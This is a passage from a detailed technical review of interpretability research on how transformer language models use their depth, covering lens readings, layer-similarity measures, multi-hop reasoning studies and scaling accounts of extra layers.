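Most early predictions turn out to be wrong. When one of the ten most common tokens ranked first at layer 1, the final layer's top prediction was different about 80% of the time. For tokens outside the hundred most common, the figure was close to 100%. According to the researchers, early layers haven't yet gathered enough context from other tokens or retrieved stored facts, so the best available prediction is a word that is common in general.

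The guess of common tokens may come from the lens rather than the model, because any probe trained to match the final predictions will default to common tokens when the residual stream contains little useful information. With the plain logit lens, by contrast, tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the early layers, though this lens is unreliable at that depth.

Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, but training pushes the lens towards this result anyway. They also retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which is good evidence that its frequency during the lens's training didn't cause the result. It is safer to conclude that the early stream contains too little accessible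 information for a linear step to do much better than guessing common words than to conclude that the model itself uses "the" as a provisional answer, which neither check can show.

### Whether simple tokens settle earlier

The same researchers recorded the average layer at which the model's final choice of token first became the top-ranked one. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the figures for facts cover only correct answers.

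| Type of token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | about 20 | about 20 |
| Facts with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

Prepositions and punctuation also become the top prediction in early layers. The pattern is similar when measured by the layer after which the token stays the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models use depth according to complexity, with easy tokens needing fewer layers.

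The result for determiners is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lens favors common words by default. If it ranked "the" first at layer 5 for every text, it would be right there for "the" and wrong for nouns, even if the model needed the same amount of computation to choose either. The revision rates show that a common word ranked first at an early layer is usually not the final answer, so one couldn't safely stop the model there.

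The results for facts avoid most of this problem because the answers are rarely among the most common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer first become the top prediction at around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The later tokens are easier to predict partly because the earlier ones are now in the text. For example, "City" is an obvious continuation of "New York", so the model may predict it without recalling the fact again.

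Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers to predict because the model also has to prepare for the rest of the answer. But when the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a longer answer did not appear later, on average, than a one-token answer. The difference may also come from the facts themselves, since names that split into several tokens tend to be less common.

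Overall, tokens that are predictable from the preceding text seem to become readable at earlier layers. The remaining layers may still change the model's confidence or write information at that position for use at later positions, but neither effect would show up in the rank of the current prediction.

### Choosing between answer options

On tasks with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the valid answers (A, B, C and D, for instance) rising to the top ranks in the first half of the model. In the second half, their order changes until one of them ranks first. On a sentiment task, "positive" stays ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

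Gupta and colleagues tested this with an intervention that doesn't rely on the lens. They ran the model on a sentiment question, copied the residual stream at the token where the answer would come, and pasted it into the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but when they did it in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

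This experiment gives stronger evidence than the lens alone because it measures an effect on the output. After an early paste, the remaining attention sublayers can still read the multiple-choice question and replace what was pasted, but after a late paste they evidently don't. The experiment locates the depth at which the type of answer becomes fixed at the final token. It doesn't show where the model computes which letter is correct, and some of that computation could happen earlier, at the tokens of the question.

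The lens predicted the depth of the change well in three of the four models but failed in Llama 3 8B. There, it ranked "neutral" near the top on the sentiment task, though that wasn't an option, and it sometimes ranked a lower-case version of an answer letter above the letter itself. The definition required the top ranks to contain all the valid options and nothing else, so these invalid tokens moved the lens's estimate to a later layer.

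### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined several readings into a hypothesis that models work in four stages. They based it on 16 models, including the GPT-2 and Pythia models from their deletion experiments.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main signal |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; large attention writes compared with MLP writes |
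| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Probes improve; the logit lens makes little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More prediction neurons; the logit lens approaches the output |
| Residual sharpening | Remove outdated features and narrow the prediction | More suppression neurons than prediction neurons |

For the first stage, the researchers measured how much of each layer's attention goes to the previous five tokens. The share is highest in early layers, as expected if these layers combine neighbouring tokens. They also found that the ratio of the attention output's norm to the MLP output's norm is high in the first few layers and lower later, except for a rise in the last layer of the GPT-2 models. Busigin and Pinter's interventions on split words are more direct evidence for this stage.

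The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes largely from two kinds of MLP neuron. A prediction neuron raises the probability of a particular set of tokens, while a suppression neuron lowers it. Prediction neurons become common after the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the model's depth. Suppression neurons then increase sharply and outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, where the MLPs also write their longest vectors and the lens's predictions become more confident. These counts don't measure how much the model's prediction depends on either kind of neuron.

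Sharpening was tested by running each layer in a five-layer block twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident than repeating earlier ones did. Benchmark scores also improved when the repeated block lay at 80–90% of the model's depth. This suggests that the late layers push the prediction in a consistent direction, since applying them twice moves it further in that direction.

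The boundary between the second and third stages is less well supported because it depends on the logit lens. The tuned lens shows steady progress in the layers where the logit lens shows almost none. The stages could still be real, with layers after the midpoint converting features into a form the unembedding can decode, but the apparent lack of progress before the midpoint is partly a limitation of the logit lens.

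Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. For example, the indirect-object circuit's name movers, the attention heads that write the answer, are about four-fifths of the way through GPT-2 small, where the hypothesis would suggest looking mainly at MLPs. The stages are best understood as describing what is most common at each depth, and can't be used to locate a particular circuit.

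### How similar the stream is at different depths

Other researchers compare whole representations without decoding a prediction. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, reduce these comparisons to one number per model. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each passage. This gives a matrix $H$ for every layer, with one row per passage. After centring the columns, they measured the similarity of two layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA):

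$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top}H\|_F\,\|H'^{\top}H'\|_F}$$

CKA is 0 if the two layers' representations are uncorrelated across passages, and 1 if one is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The effective depth of an $L$-layer model is one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If $H_i$ is the matrix for layer $i$, this is

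$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}$$

The score would be $L$ if the layers were completely dissimilar and 1 if they were all alike.

A low score sounds like wasted depth, but the residual stream produces low scores even when every layer adds something new. Suppose all layers write vectors of the same typical size, and what each one writes is uncorrelated with what the others write. Layer 32's stream then contains everything in layer 16's stream plus an equal amount of new material, so their CKA is 16/32. In general, the CKA of layers $i$ and $j$ is $i/j$ when $i<j$. For each $j$, these values add up to $(j-1)/2$ over the earlier layers, and the average over all pairs comes to $(L+1)/2L$. The effective depth is therefore

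$$F_L = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is 1.94 for a 32-layer model and stays below 2 at any depth. The paper calls the writes in this reference case orthogonal, but the condition is stricter than being at right angles. If two layers both write the topic of a passage, in perpendicular directions, their writes are still correlated across passages.

Fifteen of the 16 models scored below their reference value. To find out why, Gahtan and colleagues calculated what a model would score with the measured write sizes and embeddings but uncorrelated writes. They then repeated the calculation with writes as similar to one another as the real ones. The last two columns of the table are derived from the gaps they report.

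| Model | Layers | Score | $F_L$ | Real sizes, uncorrelated writes | Real sizes and similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.14 | 1.94 | 3.6 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.48 | 1.94 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 4.5 | 1.21 |

The fifth column shows that uncorrelated writes of unequal size can score above $F_L$. If later layers write longer vectors, the stream changes more and the score can rise well above 2. The real scores are lower than this in every model, so the sizes of the writes can't explain them. Correlation between writes can more than explain them, since the real streams are more varied than the last column predicts.

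Gemma-3-12b is the only model above $F_L$, apparently because of very large activations at the first token. Rescaling every token's stream to the same length before averaging moved Gemma below the reference, where all the other models were.

Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that models leave most of their depth unused. Correlated writes to the residual stream can still serve different functions. CKA also ignores rotations, even though rotating the stream changes the input to every later neuron. The measure poorly predicts which layers one can delete, and in the Qwen3.5 family lower scores relative to depth correlate with better benchmark results.

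Perhaps the most persuasive reason not to treat this score as a measure of how much useful computation the layers do is that it hardly distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. Llama-3.1-8B scores about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while OLMo-2-7B scores nearly the same in both cases. In OLMo-2-7B and 13B, the gap below the reference also stayed close to 40% through training on trillions of tokens, though the models presumably learned a great deal.

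The score can also miss changes that determine the answer. Suppose one component of the stream varies with the topic of the passage, with a variance of 100, and another carries the answer to a question, with a variance of 1. If a layer replaces the answer with an unrelated one, the CKA between its input and output is still 0.9999. Averaging over tokens hides more, because a write that matters at only one token contributes little to a passage's average. A single number for a whole model also cannot show whether its early or late layers do more.

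### Which layers serve other tasks best

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the residual stream at one layer. Probes often work best at a layer before the last. Lad and colleagues trained probes on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and accuracy peaked around the middle of the model. They also cite work in which probes for places and dates improved smoothly but substantially through the early and middle layers. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) examines when intermediate layers provide better features than the final one.

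A likely reason is that the last layers prepare the stream for the unembedding. In "the bank of the river", the final layer at "bank" has to predict "of", and the kind of bank matters little for that prediction. An easily read meaning is more useful in a middle layer, because later layers and tokens may need it. This would explain why late layers can be worse for other tasks and still be essential for predicting the next token.

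A probe can find information that the model no longer uses at that depth. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it, so a probe might well recover the numbers in an arithmetic question from the second half of Llama 3.1 8B, even though the answer barely changed when Csordás and colleagues erased the question tokens' residual streams in that half. A linear probe can also miss information that the model's non-linear layers can use.

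Interventions can help separate information a model uses from information that is merely present. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes a search for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's prediction. Removing those directions from the model's residual stream tended to affect its output disproportionately, so the lens seems to rely on much of the same information as the model.

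## Comparisons across model depths and problem difficulties

Researchers can study late layers by comparing problems of different difficulty and models with different numbers of layers. If hard problems need more steps, and each step uses the previous step's result, late layers should matter more on hard problems than on easy ones. If extra layers let a model take more steps, a deeper model should compute things that a shallower one doesn't.

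### The depth score

To test whether harder problems use later layers, Csordás and colleagues summarised each model's use of its layers in one number, the depth score. They skip each layer in turn, measure how much this changes what subsequent layers write at later tokens, and average the change over those layers. This gives an importance $e_l$ for each layer $l$. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

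$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\, e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

An 80-layer model scores 40.5 if all its layers are equally important, and less if the early ones matter more.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score on two datasets, with 20 random examples at each level of difficulty. MQuAKE contains questions that require a known number of facts in sequence, with each step called a hop. MATH contains mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty rating in either the Llama 3.1 or the Qwen 3 models. They conclude that the models use the same amount of computation on every problem and don't break hard problems into parts.

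A large shift towards later layers would probably have shown up. Suppose that layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model each have an importance of 1 and the rest have 0.1, which gives a score of 24.1. If hard problems raised layers 41 to 50 to an importance of 1, the score would be 27.8. But if they raised only layers 41 and 42, it would be 24.8, and 20 examples might not be enough to detect the difference.

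The score can also stay the same when a model uses more layers, because the average layer number may not change if a hard problem makes both some earlier and some later layers more important. The score also includes only effects at later tokens, so it omits computation that affects only the current prediction. When the answer is a single token, the score may therefore omit the last step of the reasoning.

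### Qwen2.5 models and their reasoning-trained versions

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. They call this layer the effective depth and locate it in three ways:

- **Cosine:** the average cosine between what layers write and the residual stream turns from negative to positive.
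- **Lens divergence:** the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- **Token overlap:** the overlap between the lens's five likeliest tokens and the model's first exceeds 0.3.

They applied these measures to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, whose high-school contest problems are much harder than GSM8K's. The table gives the effective depth of the instruction-tuned models as a fraction of their layers. Each cell lists the values for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in that order.

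| Model | Layers | Cosine | Lens divergence | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61, 0.75, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64, 0.75, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction is roughly constant across model sizes and tasks. By the cosine measure, it is higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of their 12 models, including all four in the table, but higher on AIME24 than on GSM8K in only three. The change between HellaSwag and GSM8K therefore probably reflects the type of text more than its difficulty.

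DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained versions of these models to write long chains of thought, but their effective depth did not increase. For example, by the cosine measure, both the 14B base model and its reasoning-trained version switch at 65% of their depth on AIME24. Reasoning training could improve a model without changing how it uses its layers, since a chain of thought lets it spread its reasoning steps over many tokens.

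The switch point varies far more between the three measures than between tasks. In the 32B model on HellaSwag, the switch comes at a fractional depth of 0.69 by cosine, 0.95 by lens divergence and 0.97 by token overlap. Since the model has 64 layers, that leaves about 20, 3 and 2 layers after the switch, respectively. If the lens's prediction stays far from the final one until the last few layers, those layers must either have a large direct effect or convert the prediction to a form the unembedding can decode. Neither supports the claim that a large share of the late layers is unused.

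Individual results can also be erratic. The reasoning-trained 1.5B model has a lens-divergence score of 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24, but 0.07 on GSM8K, which places the switch at one of its first layers. A brief spike in divergence at the start could cause this, because the threshold depends on the maximum divergence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially those based on the lens, are somewhat unstable. The findings support the claim that the overall pattern changes little between tasks more strongly than the claim that the models stop composing results at any particular depth.

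### Stories with a controlled number of steps

A written solution to a hard contest problem still contains many easy tokens, such as the second half of a word or an equals sign, so averages over the whole answer may hide the few tokens that need more computation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions with one-token answers.

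Their questions are short family stories. In a two-hop story, for example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The correct next word is "daughter". The researchers generated 100 stories at each length from two to ten hops and tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they did poorly on the task, so they may not have been computing the steps.

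These readings don't establish that long stories need more steps of computation. The right answer might gain on the other answers at the same layers in every story, but gain less in long ones because the model is less certain. It would then rank first at a later layer in long stories.

Curth and colleagues also intervened in the computation by changing one relationship in a story and running the model on both versions. They then copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the original run into the changed run, and measured how far the original answer recovered. Information has moved from the changed word to other tokens by the layer where copying at that word no longer restores the answer, and it has reached the last token by the layer where copying there does. The layers in between move and combine information. The researchers used up to 30 stories for each combination of model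 and length.

In most pretrained models, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. On average it also reached the last token earlier, though not in stories with more varied relationships. Longer problems thus seem to change how the models use their depth, mainly by starting the exchange of information earlier. The depth score might not detect this change, since it is different from using later layers.

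GPT-2 and Pythia models were then trained on 1,000 of these stories. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights. With both methods, the trained models began mixing information in earlier layers and finished in later ones when the story was longer, so they used more layers for harder problems.

Full training changed how models used their depth more than LoRA did. The fully trained models mixed information between tokens throughout the stack, and their lens readings reached the right answer later for longer stories. However, these models lost their general ability to model language and became less accurate on stories of 11 to 15 hops. The LoRA models kept both their general ability and their accuracy on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had no spare layers for longer stories,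 and that ordinary models can't use all their layers for one task because they need some for general work, such as assembling words.

### The order in which steps appear

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the usual account of multi-hop reasoning, in which early layers identify the intermediate result and later layers use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports logit lens readings that fit this account. In the model it studied, the intermediate entity had become likely at the word for the first relation by layer 5. After layer 5, the final answer became more likely at the word for the second relation.

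Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order can fail to hold on questions with more hops. They used Patchscopes, which copies a residual stream vector into a blank slot in another prompt and lets the model generate a description of it. The table shows the average layer at which each result first became readable, on MQuAKE questions the model answered correctly. They read the first intermediate result at the last token of the question's subject, and the answer at the last token of the question.

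| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first intermediate result | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, first intermediate result | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate result. Filtering out noisy descriptions did not change this order. In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, the answer becomes readable after the first intermediate result for every number of hops tested. However, GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, compared with 275 for Llama.

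An answer can become readable in early layers even if the model hasn't worked it out. A question that asks for a continent has only a few plausible answers, so a model can guess one without following the chain of facts. Liu and colleagues call this early recall "intuition-like". Their interventions suggest that it influences the final answer, especially in weaker models and on longer questions. Later attention layers select among the facts the model has recalled.

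This doesn't rule out step-by-step circuits. An early layer could produce a guess at the answer while later layers derive it through intermediate results, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a direct and a two-step route from Dallas to Austin. But the layer at which an answer first becomes readable evidently doesn't reliably indicate how many steps the model took.

The link between reasoning steps and depth is much clearer in models trained only on multi-hop questions. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions with two, three or four hops without writing out any steps. As the number of hops increased, the number of layers the models needed grew linearly, which the researchers also explain theoretically, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. General-purpose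 models may therefore fail to use their depth this way because ordinary text contains too few suitable examples, even though the architecture allows it.

### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

To test whether deeper models compute new things, Csordás and colleagues compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, 1,344 in all. Each map tries to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's residual stream on the same text. Its relative error is

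$$\frac{\|h^{14B}_l - f_{lm}(h^{1.5B}_m)\|}{\|h^{14B}_l\|}$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one.

Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, forming a diagonal on a grid of all the pairs. For example, the best match for layer 24 of the large model should be around layer 14 of the small one. If the large model instead did everything the small one does and then used its other 20 layers for new computations, those 20 layers should be hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is mostly a "stretched out" version of the small one, which does the same work in more, smaller steps.

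They caution that this is only one pair of models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) provides broader evidence from 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, it identifies which texts produce similar activations and compares these nearest neighbours between layers and models. Layers at corresponding depths had the most similar nearest neighbours, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

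A diagonal is only limited evidence against new computations in the large model. Both models start with the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so their first layers should resemble each other, and so should their last. If the layers in between change gradually, the best matches will tend to fall along a diagonal even if the large model also computes something new.

The new computation could be in the part that the map fails to predict. If the relative error is 0.3, for instance, the unexplained part has 9% of the stream's squared norm, which is ample for an intermediate result that may need only one direction. The error also weights every direction by its size, not by its effect on later layers or on the output. A linear map can also fail even when both models represent the same information, if one encodes it non-linearly.

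### Three ways to use extra layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* is more quantitative and compares three explanations of how extra layers might reduce a model's loss.

| Account | What extra layers do | What happens in a deeper model |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Carry out further steps, each using earlier results | Existing steps stay at the same layer numbers, and new ones follow |
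| Smooth refinement | Divide one continuous transformation into finer steps | Each layer changes the stream less, in nearly the same direction as its neighbours |
| Averaging | Add more rough estimates of the same result | Each layer changes the stream less, and neighbouring changes are only weakly related |

The averaging account goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie, who argued in 2016 that residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks. The reasoning is easiest to see with linear layers. If two layers write $f$ and $g$ times their inputs, an input $x$ leaves them as

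$$(1+g)(1+f)x = x + fx + gx + gfx$$

Only the last term passes through both layers. A network of $L$ such layers is a sum over $2^L$ paths, each of which uses some layers and bypasses the others. If every layer in a 24-layer network multiplies its input by 0.2, a path through $k$ layers is scaled by $0.2^k$. When paths are weighted by this factor, the average path runs through only four of the 24 layers. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

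Averaging reduces error because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose each of $L$ layers writes $(m + \epsilon_l)/L$, where $m$ is the change the model needs and $\epsilon_l$ is that layer's own error. The layers' writes add up to $m$ plus the average error. If the errors are independent with mean square $s^2$, the average error has mean square $s^2/L$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss is proportional to $1/L$.

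### Angles between layers in Pythia

The paper measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer, using about 2 million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn the stream by nearly 90°. The layers between them turn it much less, by about 26° in the paper's idealised version of the typical pattern. About 99.6% of tokens follow this pattern. The streams of the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly turn at all in the middle layers, as expected if a massive activation dominates them.

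Very few tokens stopped changing, whereas the composition account predicts that simple tokens should stop early while harder ones continue. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer turned the residual stream was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The first and last layers turned the stream by large angles in models of every depth. A deeper model thus has more middle layers that each do less, while its first and last layers seem to keep their own functions.

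Successive changes to the stream pointed in very different directions, which is evidence against smooth refinement. This is still compatible with averaging, in which all the layers estimate the same change $m$, because each estimate can be mostly error. If the cosine between successive changes is 0.1, the squared error of each estimate, $s^2$, is nine times $\|m\|^2$. Averaging over 22 layers reduces the squared error to 41% of $\|m\|^2$, and averaging over 44 reduces it to 20%.

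Qwen2.5 and OPT models gave similar results, except that the last layer of the OPT models did not turn the residual stream by a large angle on average.

### How loss falls with depth

The researchers also estimated how much depth contributes to the loss. They used data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study that trained many models to find the best balance between model size and training data. They assumed that width $w$, depth $\ell$ and the number of training tokens $D$ contribute separately:

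$$L = L_0 + a\,w^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $L_0$ is the part that no model can remove. The researchers fitted this formula to 203 training runs, after excluding the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent $\beta$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value of 1 that averaging predicts. It was 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average.

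The good overall fit is weaker evidence about depth than about the formula as a whole, because the wider Chinchilla models are usually deeper too. Their depth grows roughly as $w^{0.67}$, so the fitted width term also falls as a power of depth, with an exponent of about 1.5. Only departures from this trend can distinguish the effect of depth from that of width. The uncertainty is also unclear, because refitting on random resamples of the data gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the original error of 0.3.

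### Toy models of refinement and averaging

An exponent near 1 is not enough to identify the mechanism, so the researchers trained small networks on targets for which they knew the right way to use depth. A 128-layer teacher network produced the targets, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate it. The networks had MLPs and a residual stream but no attention.

When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, its computation was smooth and the students could imitate it in larger steps. In a student with $\ell$ layers, each layer then makes an error of about $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, they add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}/\ell^2 = \ell^{-3/2}$, and the loss, which depends on the square of the total error, falls as $\ell^{-3}$. The measured exponent approached 3 after enough training.

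When the teacher's layers had unrelated weights, its computation resembled a random walk that a shallower student could not reproduce step by step. The exponent was then close to 1, and the students' residual streams behaved much like those in Pythia.

In another version of the students, each layer had a second MLP to estimate the midpoint of its step, which is a standard way to follow a smooth curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher, but it stayed near 1 with the irregular one.

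The Chinchilla exponent of 1.2 is much closer to the second result, but the smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1 when its output probabilities were sharply peaked. The students in that case had not finished training. The researchers argue that incomplete training can't explain the Chinchilla result, because the formula has a separate term for the amount of data. That argument is plausible, but it holds only if depth and training length don't interact.

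### How firmly the evidence favours averaging

Averaging explains the results better than smooth refinement, but the evidence is not decisive. Besides the problem with incomplete training, the angles between successive changes were far from zero even in students that had learned from the smooth teacher, so large angles in Pythia don't rule out refinement.

The case against composition is even weaker, because none of the toy-model experiments tested it. The angle measurements show how much a layer changes the residual stream, but not what it adds. A layer could turn the stream by 26° by carrying out a new step or by adding another estimate of an earlier step's result. Token representations might also keep changing in late layers after the model has completed every step the current prediction requires, because it is adjusting its confidence or preparing information for later tokens.

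The paper allows for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs in sequence and the layers within each group average their outputs. A deeper model would then have larger groups rather than more of them. As support, the paper repeats the Space Needle experiment on Pythia-12B and finds an early group of layers that recalls facts about the subject and a later one that extracts "Seattle". Restoring the residual stream at any of several layers in a group recovers much of the answer, which the paper takes as a sign of redundancy. But the restored stream also contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that token, so restoring it could recover the answer at many depths even if only one layer had recalled the fact.

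Garcia's layer-replacement tests are mixed evidence for averaging, because most neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B could replace each other but none in Qwen3-8B could.

If averaging happens within groups of layers, a model may have several rough copies of the same circuit step in neighbouring layers. Ablating one copy would then do little damage, even if the step were essential. Grouped averaging would also explain why relative depth is often a better guide than layer number for finding a similar circuit in a larger model.

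### Evidence that extra depth does new work

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models on a public leaderboard and found that greater depth strongly predicted higher scores ($p < 0.0001$), even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. Averaging would also make deeper models better, so this is not direct evidence of composition. The regression also doesn't control for the amount or quality of training data, and developers may train their deepest models more carefully.

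According to Csordás and colleagues, all the earlier studies that skipped, swapped or parallelised layers found that performance fell much more on maths tasks than on others. This would be expected if maths tasks require a sequence of steps that depend on one another, but errors that build up over a long answer could have the same effect.

Average loss can also hide useful composition. If 1% of tokens require an extra step, and deeper computation lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the average falls by 0.005. The best 1.7B model that Kapl and colleagues grew from the middle may be an example, since it did better on maths word problems than the standard model at the same overall loss. A scaling law could therefore predict average loss accurately but miss the cases where depth matters most.

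The clearest cases of composition come from models trained for it, such as the multi-hop models of Yao and colleagues and the arithmetic models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch. Among the arithmetic models, MoEUT, which applies the same group of layers repeatedly, showed the strongest tendency to use more depth for later steps.

Sharing layers may help here. Suppose a problem requires two successive multiplications. A standard transformer must learn to multiply in both an early layer and a later one, because the early layer can't run a second time. If training rarely requires the second multiplication, the later layer may never learn it. MoEUT runs the same layers on every pass, so it can reuse what they have learned at a greater depth. This would explain why MoEUT used more of its depth for later steps than the standard transformer did.
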